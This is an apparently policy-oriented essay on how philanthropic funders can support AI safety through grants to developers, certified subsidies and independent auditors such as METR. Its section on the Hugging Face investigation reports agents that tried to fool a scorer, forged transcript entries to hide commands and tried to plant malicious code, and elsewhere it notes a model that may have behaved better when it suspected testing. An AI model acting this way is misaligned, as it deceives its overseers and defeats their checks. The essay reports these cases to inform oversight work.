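In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread evenly over three years. OpenAI was then a young nonprofit that worked mostly on advancing AI. It had asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a partnership instead. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

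Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. It wanted a close relationship with an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, did leading research and employed top researchers, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It believed such organisations would strongly influence whether people could do good safety research, whether other researchers respected that research, and how policy discussions went if powerful AI arrived soon.

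Open Philanthropy based the size of its OpenAI grant on the view that, if transformative AI came within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that only worked on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI roughly once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Before any renewal, Open Philanthropy would ask whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing AI risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one.

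The announcement also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI staff reviewed the announcement before publication.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI as larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman still thought the sum was too small to matter much to OpenAI, and therefore concluded that the two organisations were really exchanging public approval. This is the worry that funders lose their critical distance. A board seat makes it worse in one respect, because a director who learns something alarming usually has a duty to keep it confidential. Staying outside doesn't guarantee distance either, as METR's reluctance to compare developers shows. Open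 Philanthropy did at least publish its connections to OpenAI, so that readers like Hoffman could judge them.

In early 2018 OpenAI listed Karnofsky as one of four directors. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and was among the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. Most of OpenAI's staff rebelled, Altman returned within a week, and Toner and several other directors left.

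Supporters of the grant point out that Open Philanthropy was right about how important OpenAI would become. They say Karnofsky made room for safety and governance in the leadership's discussions, though confidentiality prevents them from describing specific results. They also doubt that the money sped OpenAI up, because they think OpenAI would probably have raised its next round and created the for-profit company sooner without it. Karnofsky said in 2023 that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and that he did not count it among Open Philanthropy's worse grants.

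Critics reply that the money gave OpenAI more time to find a breakthrough, and that the endorsement encouraged people worried about AI risk to work there. Some defenders agree that these recruits mattered far more than the $30 million, and that some of them helped OpenAI advance faster. Critics also say that the people who cared most about safety didn't fight to keep the board seat.

That last criticism is the most useful to a funder. The published terms mention no right to name Karnofsky's successor, so the influence depended on one person staying on the board. In 2023 the directors used the strongest power a board has and fired Altman, but the decision lasted less than a week because staff wanted him back. The grant still looks like a reasonable bet for 2017, when few organisations offered such access for $30 million. A donor could not repeat it now, because the value of the foundation's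 stake implies that OpenAI is worth about $500 billion, and $30 million would buy 0.006% of that.

### Two promises that developers did not keep

OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It publicly promised to give the project, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Less than a year later, both leaders of the team had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it, reassigning about 25 people.

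*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never got close to 20%. It received far less through the company's quarterly budgets, and managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. Most of the sources said the shortage grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman, in which Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, took part. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

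OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. One source said the 20% could have meant 5% a year, or almost nothing for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only computing power that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, it grows 256-fold in four years. A fifth of the original amount would then be less than 0.1% of what the company has.

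Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards it expects to have as its models become more capable, used to commit the company to pausing development if it thought its models were unsafe. Anthropic openly dropped that commitment in the version it published in early 2026, but said it would still hold itself to the original terms if it had a substantial lead over its rivals. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Transformer for *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company had hoped the original policy would lead to legislation or a treaty, but neither had happened. He also argued that a company that stopped while others went ahead would lose its credibility on risk.

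Karnofsky, who had helped originate the policy and was by then at Anthropic, gave as a reason that the commitments had put pressure on staff to understate models' capabilities in internal risk assessments, because a high rating could have triggered a costly pause. A contract that ties money or permission to a measurement likewise gives the people measuring a reason to get the result wrong.

*Transformer*'s editor, Shakeel Hashim, accepted that Anthropic's reasoning was coherent on its own terms but objected to the company's claim that it "cannot" make such commitments alone. He wrote that "will not" would be more accurate.

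In both cases, nobody outside the company had a right to object, and OpenAI's shortfall became public only because people risked their jobs or shares to describe it. These are only two of many promises, and they don't show that a developer will break the next one. But a funder who wants a promise to hold needs it stated in measurable terms and needs some way to withhold something the company wants.

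### Paying only for certified safety

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how far such conditions might help. In the model, companies race to build a powerful AI system, and each buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A company's chance of winning is its share of all the companies' total performance. Its chance of avoiding a disaster is *s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is its safety level. A disaster at any company harms all of them.

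Safety and performance depend on computing power as follows:

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ) and p = B × Xₚ^β.

Here *p* is performance, Xₛ and Xₚ are the computing power used for safety and performance, and A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with extra computing power. The exponent θ measures how much harder a stronger system is to make safe.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, θ is 1.2, and a donor's gift lets a company double its spending on safety and performance. Safety is multiplied by 2^(0.5 − 0.6), or about 0.93. The company's odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 7%, despite the extra safety spending, because its system becomes harder to control.

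A modest subsidy to one company may make matters worse by pushing its rivals to cut corners to keep up, even if the subsidised company cares somewhat more about safety. Only an enormous subsidy reliably helps, by putting one company so far ahead that it has room to be careful, and no donor could pay for that.

Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, therefore suggests that discounts tied to a safety audit would probably work much better than a simple change in price. Jensen's *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* describes follow-up work that compares three arrangements:

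- A *safety-only subsidy* lowers the price of whatever a company buys for safety research.
- A *certified subsidy* lowers the price of all the company's inputs, but only if an auditor certifies that its spending plan will meet a safety threshold.
- A *penalty* charges a company that fails to meet the threshold.

The safety-only subsidy, the certified subsidy and the penalty all improve safety more than unrestricted funding does. The certified subsidy and the penalty can improve safety significantly more than the safety-only subsidy, and at a significantly lower cost.

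A safety-only subsidy still lets the company decide how safe to be. Displacement can happen again if the company moves some of its own money from safety into performance, and the stronger system then needs more safety work. The certified subsidy depends on how safe the company will be after it receives the money, so a company that would use the help to race doesn't qualify.

In a hypothetical case, a company spends $10 million on safety and a donor has $10 million to give. If the donor makes a safety-only grant and the company cuts its own safety spending by half the grant (50% displacement), total safety spending rises to $15 million. The donor could instead offer the $10 million on condition that the company meets a standard costing $25 million. The company would then spend another $15 million and get $10 million back, so it would accept if the extra safety were worth at least $5 million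 to it. If it refused, the donor would keep the money. The level of the standard matters because if it cost only $10 million to meet, the donor would be paying for what the company already does.

A penalty can help even the companies that might have to pay it. Suppose two rivals each earn 10 if both are careful and 6 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 13 and the careful one earns 3. Each does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 6. A penalty of 4 for rushing makes being careful the better choice for each, so both earn 10 and neither pays the penalty. Companies could reasonably prefer a harsh penalty, provided it applied to their competitors too.

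Foundations can't fine anyone, so penalties are left to governments and perhaps to insurers, which can raise premiums. Penalties also have drawbacks in some other models. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that minimum safety levels raise investment in safety, but strict ones cut profits and might drive a model provider out of the market. Tsoy studied everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) finds that rewards are the safer choice when a technology's risks are still unknown, because penalties can hold back work that turns out to be harmless.

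The case for certified subsidies also depends on several assumptions. In the race model that Jensen and colleagues built, companies choose their spending once, at the same time, and know each other's position. Real developers revise their budgets every quarter, so a certified plan may be out of date within months. Computing power is the only input in the model, although skilled people are at least as scarce. The auditor also has to judge correctly whether a plan will reach the threshold, but nobody can yet measure how safe a frontier model is. A funder would have to use a more concrete measure, such as the share of agents' actions that a tested monitor covers.

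Certified subsidies therefore need a capable auditor, and donors who prefer to fund developers need one too. Without one, they have to accept the company's own measurements, which Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's policy suggests will come under pressure. An AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, which is at least a tenth of a $10 million grant and all of a $1 million one, so small donors would need to share a certifier.

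Who pays the certifier also matters. Under recent state laws and bills on private verification, developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a design flaw. With a certified grant, the donor can choose and pay the certifier instead. A donor who wants the grant to look successful may not welcome a failing mark either, so it should commit in advance to publishing the certifier's decision.

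Governments could use the same designs on a larger scale. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* proposes tax credits for safety research and an advantage in public purchasing for systems verified as safe. The tax credits resemble a safety-only subsidy, and the purchasing advantage resembles a certified one. Going by Jensen's comparison, the purchasing advantage should do more for safety if officials have a verifier they can trust.

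### Terms to ask for and signs of failure

OpenAI has already accepted some useful terms from outsiders. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out OpenAI's protocols on conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication for the assessors who began work in November. A funder can ask for similar terms in a grant and add others on money and staff.

| Subject | Term to ask for | Sign of failure |
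|---|---|---|
| Existing spending | The company states its staff and chip-hours on the work before the grant and agrees not to cut them | Total spending on the work rises by much less than the grant |
| Computing power | A fixed number of chip-hours each quarter, with written reasons for any refusal | Managers refuse requests while the team is below its quota |
| People | Named leaders, and notice to the funder within two weeks if any of them leaves or moves | Staff move to product work and nobody replaces them |
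| Publication | A date for results, with narrow redactions on security grounds | The date passes, or only flattering results appear |
| Checking | A certifier whom the funder chooses, with access to budgets and logs | The certifier can't reproduce the company's figures |
| Payment | Instalments after each check, with unpaid money going to outside work | The company asks for the next instalment before the check |

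Headcount alone is a poor guide to how much safety work a developer does. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in court that the company told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving the team. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, and left. If everyone had stayed and moved to product teams, the company's headcount would not have fallen.

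Staff departures are a stronger signal, though they may come too late for a funder to protect its grant. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024. OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team three months earlier. Fortune also reported that the company had given staff only nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch.

Publications can also make a struggling project look healthy. In December 2023, five months before it closed, the Superalignment team released a well-regarded paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. By Kahn's account, the team never had anything close to the computing power OpenAI had promised. The refused requests for chips would have warned a funder much earlier, so the quarterly record of requests and refusals should be a condition of the first payment.

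## Funding independent evaluators and auditors

An outside evaluator can publicly report that a company refused its requests, unless it has signed away that right, whereas OpenAI's Superalignment team could not complain in public when the company refused its requests for chips. Donors who fund outside work are paying in large part for this freedom to report what a company would rather keep quiet.

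METR's report of 5 November 2026 illustrates the value of that freedom. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. It plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development by the time they do. Anthropic invited METR to look into the claim and gave it 11 weeks, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which puts the company roughly at its own threshold of two years of progress in one.

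Outside evaluators' findings also reach people who have no access to companies' internal reports. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) noted that most of what the public knows about the technology and its risks has come from the AI companies. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, sent the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident and similar risks across the industry. An OpenAI executive could have testified too, but senators would have had to allow for the company's interest in how the incident was described.

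Outsiders can compare companies, which no developer could do credibly. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded several of them. Anthropic came first overall and OpenAI led on risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the French company Mistral came last. Anthropic's lead came partly from its transparency, so a company that discloses little may be safer than its grade suggests. Still, customers and legislators can use the index as a starting point. METR deliberately avoided such comparisons in its Frontier Risk Report, which covered four developers.

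Good evaluation methods also spread to other organisations. On 28 July, METR called for independent inquiries when AI agents misbehave and published a list of questions for outsiders to answer (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). A day later, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate seven questions, six of which closely matched METR's. Any regulator or rival developer can now use the same list.

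### Research without the best models

Some donors have doubted that outside research could matter, because developers have the best models and most of the computing power. A staff member at Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, agreed that access was a real problem and that academic projects often had no effect on companies because the researchers had ignored practical constraints. But the staff member argued that many people in effective altruism were wrong to treat outside research as worthless.

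Companies often adopt ideas from universities, and benchmarks transfer especially easily. Developers can't hire everyone who could do useful work, so funding people outside these companies increases the amount that gets done. The staff member also expected outsiders to do more research by querying large models over the internet, with donors paying for computing and engineering help. The audience for this work would include policymakers and the public as well as developers' safety teams. Some topics don't require the newest systems. For example, much research on the inner workings of models can use small ones, though studying how to supervise very capable models is harder without access to the newest systems.

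Most of this is still sound. The staff member also foresaw grants to groups that would test developers' models much as consultants do. But one of the listed benefits was that outside researchers might later join developers and use their ideas there, as Ethan Perez and Collin Burns had done. That may be a good result for a research grant, but a funder of audits loses an auditor when it happens.

The reply is also a better argument for research than for auditing. University researchers can learn a lot from a small model, but nobody can use one to find out whether OpenAI's largest training run rewarded cheating. An auditor needs the developer's systems and records, and METR's work at Anthropic provides the longest public record of how outsiders use them.

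### What METR's reviews found

Anthropic writes reports arguing that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. METR checks whether the evidence supports the argument, which takes fewer people than running new tests.

The October 2025 review covered sabotage, meaning serious harm from a model that acts against its developer's wishes. METR (2025) read the unredacted report and a draft critique by an Anthropic team, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment, and both organisations revised their documents as a result of the review.

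In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough. The model may have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested, and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, so they could have missed more. METR was more confident in its assessment because people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but it is not available before a model is released, when the decision to release it is made.

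The May review covered the risk that models could automate research and development, and METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only this evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had found the model incapable of research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported otherwise.

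An insurer or legislator who learns that a company reached the right answer on weak evidence has good reason to read its next report more carefully, though an engineer at Anthropic might not have cared, since the answer was right.

Anthropic responded by sending METR a new version of the sabotage report on 3 March, and METR published reviews of both versions with an appendix on how they differed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected the public reports to include the changes. The reviews improved Anthropic's arguments and corrected an error, but they did not change its conclusions about risk and came too late to affect the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

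The November report went further because METR also had scores for three stronger models that Anthropic had not released. From the public models alone, someone could have argued that progress had not sped up apart from one jump. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was about two, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three. It attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

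METR also drew on about 15 interviews and some informal staff polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR, which had criticised Anthropic in May for leaning on a survey, warned that these answers were hard to interpret. The benchmark scores are better evidence. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the result surprised METR's researchers, which also helps METR's credibility.

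Readers can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could only describe its access in general terms and state which conclusions depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing what drove the speed-up could help others go faster. That worry is fair, but the cuts also protected Anthropic's commercial secrets. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let someone besides METR read the evidence without publishing it.

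McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also promised a company report within weeks on the pace of progress, along with new safety and security measures. Outsiders who tested developers' monitoring of their agents found weaknesses that insiders had missed.

### Six days with the Hugging Face transcripts

The investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face was a different kind of work, because something had already gone wrong and there was an enormous amount of evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, agreed on terms with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. They had planned to spend two days, but two return visits in August brought the total to six.

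The return visits mattered because the early data was skewed. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it chose by searching for signs of the break-in. By the last visit it had added a set of 1,196 that anyone could reproduce with a simple search for the agents' message board. The researchers then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that sent them. They estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. An auditor can use the same kind of test whenever a developer chooses which data to hand over.

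Even once the agents could produce the answers, they kept trying to fool the scorer, because they believed it would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had found by cheating. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have just submitted the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. The benchmark's designers estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of its tasks.

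Some agents learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, which should worry any auditor who works from logs. The researchers found forged entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These forgeries were all small experiments and easy to spot. The researchers found no agent that had hidden something important this way, but they couldn't rule it out.

The AI agents that did much of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers, and used roughly $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. One of them left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. A third described an attempt by one of the agents under study to slip malicious code into Hugging Face's private files, but didn't make clear that it was malicious. The researchers saw no deliberate lying, but weren't confident they would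 have noticed it. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of what the agents under study were trying to do, which depends more on the AI's interpretation.

OpenAI also limited what the researchers could examine. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 July as the start date. The period left out the improvised message boards that agents had used since May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. The researchers couldn't examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's repairs would work. They also couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

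OpenAI could cut any non-public information from the published version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The researchers said that, except where noted, OpenAI had cut nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, which affected some judgement calls. A commenter on the LessWrong version blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American transport accidents.

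Even so, the investigation gave the public a detailed account of what the agents did, and according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, it informed the company's own analysis. Nobody outside OpenAI has yet explained why its models were so willing to join in. A donor could pay researchers to find out, but only OpenAI can let them see the training records.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

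The embedded programmes are meant to give outsiders that kind of access for months at a time. Their terms were hard to settle. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that developers let reviewers publish promptly and be open about limits on their access. Anthropic announced its programme the next day, and a person familiar with the talks said the company had recently become more flexible.

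METR has the widest access at Anthropic, where its six researchers can publish without approval and the company can redact only a few narrow categories of information. UA.News reports in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

METR did its November work before these terms and separately from them, when Anthropic could redact anything. METR's first report under the new terms will therefore be a better test of the programme. If Anthropic again removes most of the important evidence, the categories of permitted redaction are not narrow in practice.

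Anthropic has more limited arrangements with evaluators other than METR, and says these are at an early stage. SecureBio is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and needs permission to publish. Accenture's Faculty will work on model evaluations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) and checks that models behave as intended. Anthropic is planning a middle tier of evaluators, who would get more information than SecureBio does and could publish without approval. They would have to accept redactions, but could challenge them in public.

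OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz sets out the terms they announced.

| Assessor | What it examines | Length and scope | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, on training and on testing and internal use |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a broader test of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
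| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Findings, but no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Work alongside training runs | Lessons as the work goes on, though it mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

These terms give assessors more than most outside testers have had. According to ITPro, OpenAI may show them source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of models saved during training, depending on the work. METR can set its own priorities within the one training run it is assessing. The arrangement with Transluce could become more valuable next year, when OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results affect decisions to release a model.

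Interviews are much more restricted. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule stops assessors from publishing gossip as fact. But asking OpenAI to confirm a claim also tells it what somebody has revealed, and managers may be able to guess who. Employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over outside contacts will probably consider that risk.

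This is well short of the "employee-like" access that Sam Altman promised on 12 September. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI was retreating from the promise, since it presented the agreements as part of its White House accord commitments and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The fired researchers agreed. Mikita Balesni recalled seeing auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access. When Balesni asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given what Altman had said, nobody had a good answer. Tomek Korbak called the September post an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

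OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The lack of standards is a good reason to start with a small pilot, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's pilot was narrower than its promise, because OpenAI had two examples of broader access. Anthropic had given METR broader access a month earlier. Mother Jones reports that METR had also proposed in October that outsiders who run experiments should ideally have the same codebase and infrastructure access as an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged that its agreement with METR was narrower than that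 proposal. A funder should treat the four agreements as useful but limited assessments, and judge OpenAI's longer-term commitment by the follow-on work it has promised.

### What money does not buy

Donors could double these groups' budgets without getting them any more access to developers such as OpenAI. METR staff have in the past described developers' reluctance to share access and information as a bigger obstacle than METR's own capacity. An Anthropic employee once argued the opposite, that full outside audits were not a real option because nobody was able to do them. Critics replied that METR had wanted to try but lacked the access.

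Developers and auditors can each wait for the other to act first. A grant can't make a developer open its systems, but it can pay for competent auditors, so the developer can't refuse by saying none are available. METR was ready to start at OpenAI on the day the two agreed terms because it already had the staff and a published list of questions. Paying auditors to prepare like this may be worth more than paying for a particular test that the developer has not yet agreed to.

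A funder can also help evaluators ask for the right access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information, which makes their results less reliable. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose a common way to describe types and levels of access. A funder that requires grantees to report their access in those terms can see whether a developer gave one evaluator less than another.

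Hiring is the next obstacle, and secrecy makes it harder. Under rules that METR published in February, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output, and staff can't use non-public information to comment on a developer except in official communications. These precautions are sensible, but limiting access makes it hard for a colleague to take over when a researcher leaves. An evaluator that works for two rival developers may need two nearly separate teams.

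Evaluators also need money for security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR staff are a more attractive target now that they can see some of Anthropic's secrets, so a grant may be better spent on a security engineer than on another researcher.

Developers can also hire an evaluator's staff or buy the whole organisation. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, which declined because its leaders thought it could do more good as an independent company. Few donors could match an offer like that, but donors can fund salaries that make staying affordable. They can also ask evaluation organisations to take anyone who is discussing a job with a developer off that developer's work.

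The same body should not both advise on a model and audit it. An auditor who helped design a safeguard has a reason not to find fault with it, even if nobody pays for a favourable report. American law bars a listed company's auditor from also keeping its books. An AI auditor can report a fault and test the repair, but somebody else should design the repair.

Goodfire will help OpenAI debug its models during training, so it should not later certify those models as safe. METR's case is less clear. In May it advised Anthropic to survey more people, frame the questions differently and offer finer answer options. If Anthropic follows this advice, METR will be partly judging its own ideas in a later review. This conflict of interest is less serious than one created by a private consulting contract, because METR published the advice and other people can judge it too.

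So few groups are qualified that banning auditors from advising any company they audit would leave some audits with nobody to do them. A narrower rule would ban them only from advising on the models they audit and any later models built from those. Consulting is Accenture's main business, so before treating Faculty's reports as audits, a funder should ask what else Accenture sells to Anthropic and whether Faculty's staff work on any of it.

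### What to write into the grant

Before paying for any particular test, a funder should make sure the auditor can publish its conclusions by a fixed date without the developer's approval, and can announce if the work ends early. The date matters because a report that appears weeks after a launch, as METR's reviews of Claude Opus 4.6 did, can't inform the decision to launch. If the developer won't accept these terms, the funder can still fund the project as internal safety work, but shouldn't call it an audit.

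Every redaction should be visibly marked, with its category and the auditor's view of whether it affects a conclusion. METR (2026) set a good example in March, when it judged Anthropic's redactions partly by their scope and by whether it agreed with the company's public reasons for them. The grant can also require an official or another cleared evaluator to read the full version and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. This would fit the tiered disclosure that Jackson and colleagues recommend, in which different audiences see different amounts of detail. For the November report on Anthropic, a second reader would have given the public another opinion on the evidence they couldn't see.

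A conflict-of-interest policy should list the income and credits the auditor receives from each developer, its other work for that developer, and the models it has advised on. It should also record which staff have joined a developer or come from one in the past two years.

An auditor also needs reserves so that it can afford to lose a client. Suppose it spends $8 million a year and gets $2.4 million of that from one developer. If replacing that income would take 18 months, the auditor would lose $3.6 million. Delaying some hiring might save a third of that, which leaves $2.4 million to hold in reserve. An evaluator that takes no fees should make the same calculation for free credits, because a company can withdraw them as easily as a contract. The investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of credits in six days.

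Some signs of failure appear before any scandal. One is that the auditor's scope shrinks from one agreement to the next while the developer's models grow more capable. Jacob Krell, the consultant who doubted that six people could audit Anthropic, told Global Security Mag that the test is whether the number of embedded staff grows along with the models. Another sign is that the same recommendation appears in two consecutive reviews and the developer has not acted on it. If every public report omits most of the important evidence, readers are relying on the auditor's reputation, and the funder should insist on the second reader before renewing.

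An auditor's agreement with a developer is harder to interpret than disagreement. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions in three successive reviews, but it criticised the evidence in two of them and said what would have changed its mind. If an auditor always agrees and never criticises the evidence, the company may be excellent or the auditor may be too lenient. The funder can check by paying a different auditor to repeat one of the reviews.

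## Choosing how auditors are paid

Whoever pays for an audit usually gets some say in who does it. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now, though it would prefer pooled or government money in the long run. It wrote that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

Evaluators already feel this pressure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new auditor laws, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

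### Five ways to pay

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | What it rewards | Example in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | Donors choose whom to support, but the developer decides whom to admit | Foundations and individuals | Work that donors value | METR's review team at Anthropic |
| Payment by the audited developer | The developer | The developer | Keeping the client | Accenture at Anthropic |
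| Pooled fund | The fund's managers | Several developers together | Satisfying the managers | None for audits yet; the AI Safety Fund pays for research |
| Government money | Officials | Taxpayers | Serving the agency's priorities | The UK AI Security Institute |
| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer, which recovers the cost in premiums | Predicting claims correctly | The AI Underwriting Company |

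**Donations.** METR planned from the start to pay for its work at Anthropic with its own money, according to AFP. This removes the fear of losing a fee, but critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A donor who gives because they think AI is dangerous may also be quicker to renew a grant after an alarming report than after a dull one.

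Donations can also subsidise companies that could easily pay. AVERI, which used to promote audits without doing any, has since worked on an audit of Google DeepMind. MINT Research quotes Brundage saying that AVERI took no compensation. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts credits for using models from six technology companies, including DeepMind. Its donors therefore paid for work that benefited one of the richest companies in the world. That made sense as a demonstration that such an audit was possible, but it would make less sense if repeated every year.

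**Payment by the audited developer.** Direct payment is the quickest way to get a large team working, and it puts the cost on the company that creates the risk. It also gives that company the most control. The researchers who signed September's public letter on embedded evaluators wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the developers they check. Accenture would struggle to meet that standard, because in December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic and said it would train about 30,000 staff to use Anthropic's Claude models.

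OpenAI's payment arrangements with outside testers vary. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had paid private consultants for some outside testing, and that the payment did not depend on their findings. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, although the investigators used free OpenAI credits. Apollo Research, now working inside OpenAI, generally charges a market price. Three reports about OpenAI could therefore be funded in three ways, by cash, credits and a donor, and readers would need to know how each was funded.

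In a pooled fund, developers contribute money and someone else chooses and pays the auditors, so no auditor depends on a single company for its fee. The closest existing example is the AI Safety Fund, which developers and philanthropists set up in 2023 with more than $10 million for safety research. If contributions are voluntary, a developer that objects to a report can leave. With five equal contributors, that would cut the fund's income by a fifth. The companies might also agree that they prefer lenient auditors, and a pool would not prevent that.

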